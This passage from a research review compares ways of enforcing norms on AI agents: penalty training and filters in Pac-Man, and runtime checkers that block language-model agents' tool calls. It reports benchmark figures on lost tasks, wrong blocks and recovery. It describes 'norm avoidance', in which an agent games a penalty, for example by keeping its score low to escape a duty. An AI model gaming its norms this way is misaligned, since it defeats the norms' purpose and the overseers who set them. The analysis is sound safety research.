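Combining training with the filter addresses part of this problem. The agent learns to avoid traps, and the filter stops the violations that remain avoidable. This combination produced the fewest violations in the larger maze in 2022, and in the small maze it also won the most games. The agent still needs retraining to keep playing well when the norms change, but the filter can enforce the new norms in the meantime.

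### Learning to avoid the norm

An agent that loses points for violating a norm can avoid the penalty by obeying the norm or by keeping it from applying. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls the latter "norm avoidance", which includes deliberately triggering an exception. Suppose a self-driving ambulance may pass red lights only while it is carrying a patient. If it loses points for delays and for illegal crossings, it could learn to keep patients on board longer than necessary.

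The DQN agent that seldom reached 100 points may have learned to avoid violating the early-hunting duty by keeping its score low. The duty's deadline depends on the score, so an agent that stays below 100 never misses it. The results don't show whether the agent learned this or failed to learn the game. The 2022 norm bases that lifted the ghost ban after a first violation created a similar incentive.

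Avoiding situations where a norm applies can be right. A robot that stays out of an alcove because a cat might follow it in also avoids a situation where the norm would restrict it, and training is supposed to teach this. Whether avoidance is acceptable depends on the norm's purpose. The ban on touching the cat is meant to protect the cat, and staying away does that. But the duty to eat a ghost early is meant to make Pac-Man eat one, so staying below 100 points defeats its purpose. Training with a penalty can't separate the two cases, because the agent loses no points in either.

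A filter added after training is less vulnerable to this, since the policy was trained without the norms and so had no incentive to get around them. For an agent trained on the norms, few violations are not enough evidence of compliance. It would also help to record how often each norm applies and check whether that number falls during training.

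## What does rule checking cost agents built on language models?

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuide* that commercial language models are large and their weights are closed, so retraining one on a single company's norms is often impractical. The company can still check its agent's actions at run time, because this doesn't require access to the weights.

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it make tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for instance to cancel a booking or run a command. The program returns each result to the model as text, and the model then writes another call or replies to the user. A rule checker examines each call before the tool carries it out.

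Most researchers who build such checkers test them against attacks, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) observes. Fewer report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the check, and their results range from large losses to large gains.

### How a check on a tool call works

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response if they hold. In their example, an attempt to transfer money triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can respond in four ways:

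- stop the run
- ask the user whether to go ahead
- tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose another action
- carry out a different action that the rule's author chose in advance

The Pac-Man supervisor was able to remove forbidden moves before the policy chose because there were at most five possible moves. A language model can write an unlimited number of different calls, so a checker has to wait for the model to propose one and then judge it. If the checker blocks the call, there is no ranked list from which to take the second-best action, and the outcome depends on the response to the block.

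In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use "gates", short programs that read an airline's database before a call changes it. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try again.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, LeanGuard, which denies every call that no permit covers. A permitted call must also meet every requirement that applies. In an online shop, for example, the customer must own the order and have confirmed the exact change, and the agent must already have looked up the order's status. LeanGuard blocks a call if it can't evaluate a rule, but the call goes through if a gate crashes.

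### A clean-up that looks like a deletion

Suppose an agent prepares a sales report every night. It copies customer records into a temporary folder, calculates the figures, deletes the copies to free disk space and uploads the report. To protect its customer data, the company adds a rule in AgentSpec's form:

```
rule @protect_customer_data
trigger  shell_command
check    is_destructive_cmd
         path_contains("customers")
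enforce  stop
end
```

The agent now proposes to delete everything in the folder `customers/tmp`. Both conditions hold, so the rule blocks the command, although the files are only copies. The rest of the night depends on the last part of the rule:

| Response | The clean-up | The report |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Doesn't happen | Nobody receives it |
| Ask a person | Happens once somebody approves | Arrives late |
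| Explain the block and let the agent replan | Happens only if the rule leaves a permitted way to do it | Arrives if the agent carries on without the clean-up |
| Move the files to a quarantine folder instead | The files leave the folder but still fill the disk | Arrives if there is enough space |

Stopping protects the original records, but it also leaves extra copies of them on the disk, which may break another of the company's rules.

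Replanning helps only if the agent has a permitted alternative. An agent that reads "no deletions in customer folders" might try to delete the files one at a time, and the rule would block every attempt. It would do better to upload the report and tell the staff that the files are still there. If the rule allowed the agent to delete files it had created, and the message included that exception, the agent could check which files those were and submit a narrower command.

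All four responses deal with only one night's block, which will recur the next night. To prevent it, the rule's author has to decide whether a temporary copy counts as customer data. The same kind of definition connected eating a ghost with going north.

### Permitted tasks with and without a check

Most of the measurements come from τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, an online shop and a phone company. Another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and its success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

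In some tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent has to refuse. A checker that blocked every change would do well on these, so Kang and colleagues report them separately from tasks that need a permitted change. They ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks, 26 of which need a permitted change:

| Check | Permitted changes completed | Forbidden requests handled correctly |
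|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 86.5% |
| ToolGuard: fixed code for each tool | 21.2% | 96.9% |
| PolicyGuard: a second model checks each proposed change against the conversation and explains any block | 44.2% | 100% |
| PolicyGuide: a second model follows the whole procedure and tells the agent the next step | 58.7% | 97.9% |

The fixed code halved the share of permitted changes the agent completed. The drop is too large to be chance in 104 runs, though 26 tasks are a small sample of what customers ask for. The agent completed 19.2% of these tasks in all four attempts both with and without ToolGuard, so the drop seems to have come mostly from tasks it completed only some of the time without ToolGuard.

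AgentSpec caused a smaller loss in a test with a simulated household robot. Its rules stopped the robot before dangerous actions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot no longer completed any hazardous tasks, but it also completed fewer safe tasks. Its completion rate on those fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it had completed without the rules.

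Reddy and colleagues found that their four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs on the same 50 airline tasks. They repeated the test with 750 new runs and again found a gain of about 12 percentage points. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

The gain has the same explanation as the shielded agents' extra wins in Snake, where the filter prevented actions that already carried a penalty in the score. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including forbidden ones, and a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The gates turn some of these failures into successes.

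In the online shop, the tools already block many forbidden changes. Gates brought no gain there, and the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, which could be chance. The gates in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* had no significant effect on τ²-bench either.

The overall success rate can also rise without the agent completing more permitted changes. The airline tasks include 24 that call for a refusal, and the cancellation gate probably helped most with those. ToolGuard shows that success rates for refusals and permitted changes can diverge widely.

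### Wrong blocks

Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution and counted it as wrong if that solution makes the blocked change. These are the totals from several runs:

| Gate | Right blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage charges must match the allowance | 2 | 40 |
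| Number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 0 |

One in five blocks was wrong, and the baggage gate made two thirds of these errors. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain in success. In the online shop, a programming error made the gates reject corrected requests that the shop's own tools would have accepted, so an agent could follow the explanation it received and still be blocked again.

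Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent deliberately risky instructions, and their rules flagged 333 of the programs it wrote. Acting as the user, the researchers inspected these programs and released 58 as harmless. In four of the 25 risk categories, they released every flagged program. If the rules had stopped the run instead of asking the user, the agent would have lost all 58 harmless programs. Ordinary work contains fewer real violations, so a larger share of blocks would probably be wrong.

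LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench. It stopped 164 of these only because of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and another 72 because of software faults. Most of the 164 broke the rule that lets the agent modify each shop order only once. When LeanGuard gave no reasons for its blocks, task completion fell from 73.9% to 65.3% in the shop domain and by less than a percentage point in the other two domains. The limit on order changes may have caused part of the shop's drop, and rerunning the shop tasks without it would show how much.

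Some wrong blocks occur because a rule's wording is open to interpretation. Whether a customer has agreed to a change is harder to settle than whether a ghost in Pac-Man is within range of a move. Kang and colleagues classified all 43 requirements in the airline policy and found that software could check only 14 from the tool call alone. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on facts the agent has to look up, as do all 28 requirements in the shop policy.

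Readers of the same conversation can disagree about whether such requirements were met. When LeanGuard gave reasons for its blocks, a language model that reviewed its decisions classified 97 calls as wrongly allowed. In 38 of these cases, the dispute was over whether the customer had consented to a change that needed confirmation.

A language model can also turn a vague instruction into a rule that is far too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the household robot. One instruction was not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results. The model turned it into a ban on all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering a houseplant.

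### Does the agent recover after a block?

Unlike the Pac-Man policy, a language model can read an explanation of why the checker blocked its action. To test whether this helps, Sankar and colleagues ran 278 τ²-bench tasks with five Qwen models, which are small by current standards. They ran the tasks once without a checker, once with a checker that blocked actions without explanation, and once with a checker that returned the rule the action broke and a hint after each block.

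| | No check | Block without a reason | Block with a reason and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Unexplained blocks lowered the number of completed tasks by 53 out of 1,390, and explained blocks lowered it by 25. Explanations seem to have recovered about half of the loss, but the evidence is weak because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight.

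Replanning also accounts for only part of that difference. With explanations, the agents completed 35 tasks after recovering from a block, compared with 25 without. That is 10 of the 28 extra tasks. The other 18 may be due to luck, or the explanations may have helped in some other way.

The 9% recovery rate makes the agents look worse than they were. In about a fifth of blocks, the policy didn't allow the action at all or the agent had already done it, so there was nothing to retry. In another third, the agent had tried to use tools on the customer's phone and needed a different tool. The agent needed to correct details, complete an earlier step or get the customer's approval in fewer than half of the blocks.

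The agents also repeated blocked calls. After 30% of unexplained blocks, their next attempt was the same call, which LeanGuard denied again. With explanations, the figure was 22%. Pac-Man similarly waited beside a forbidden power pellet, but its situation hadn't changed, so its policy had no basis for choosing differently. The language model agents sometimes repeated a call even though the denial had added new text to their input.

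Reddy and colleagues saw the same behaviour in one airline task, where GPT-4o mini kept triggering a gate and failed all five attempts. Its success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% across the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, so about two thirds of those runs still failed. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on 18 such tasks. Stronger models may recover more often, although the two sets of tasks differ. Reddy and colleagues didn't test gates that give no reason, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from replanning.

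In the phone company's tasks, which involve long sequences of diagnosis and repair, guiding the agent before it proposed a change worked better than intervening only once it did. PolicyGuide turns the company's policy into a flow chart. Before each reply to the customer, a second model finds the agent's place in the chart and identifies the next uncompleted step. With PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 completed 84.9% of the tasks that needed a permitted change, compared with 18.0% on its own and 20.8% with PolicyGuard, which intervenes only when the agent proposes a change.

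Kang and colleagues then kept the second model but gave it the original policy text instead of the flow chart. The share of permitted changes that the agent completed in all four attempts was no higher than with no check, in any of the three domains. PolicyGuide stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again can get through. Its results therefore don't show what an agent would lose under a binding check.

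Letting the agent replan can also allow more violations than halting it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitored a household robot and intervened when its estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. When the monitor added a warning to the robot's instructions, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37% and the robot completed 80.4% as many tasks as it originally had. The strictest of the versions that halted the robot reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed fewer tasks.

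The checker can also correct a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a similar call that the rules allow. It found one for 88 of 252 calls blocked because of their details, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran it only on records of finished tasks, so its effect on task completion is unknown. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method, and a customer who had asked for something else might not accept that.

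### Tasks that no permitted action can complete

Explaining why an action was blocked doesn't help an agent when the task requires that action. Sankar and colleagues also used ordinary tasks from DTap, another benchmark, and allowed the agents to read records but not change them. The completion rate fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, although the agents received a reason for every block. On travel tasks it fell from 66.6% to zero, because booking a flight requires changing a record. On phone company tasks, which rarely require changes in this benchmark, it stayed at 75%.

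This corresponds to the region ban in Pac-Man, which covered food the player needed to win. The norm itself causes most of the loss, so a better agent could recover little of it.

A block near the start of a task can also make all later steps impossible. LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients in the medical tasks, and this was the first obstacle in 992 of the 1,918 cases that agents completed only without the check.

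### Delay

Rules written as code add almost no delay. AgentSpec took about 1 millisecond on average to check its conditions for the household robot, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds, and about 3 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds.

Checks that use a language model take longer. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares its checker, which is based on an editable tree of policies, with a separate language model that judges each action. Jev-Guard took 1.33 seconds per ordinary task, while the language model took 4.80 seconds. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the language model, but this difference could be due to chance.

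With PolicyGuide, an average shop task took 194 seconds instead of 35, and the second model added about $0.34 to its cost. Asking a person can take even longer, because the task waits until somebody answers. For the agent that prepares its report at night, the answer may not come until morning.
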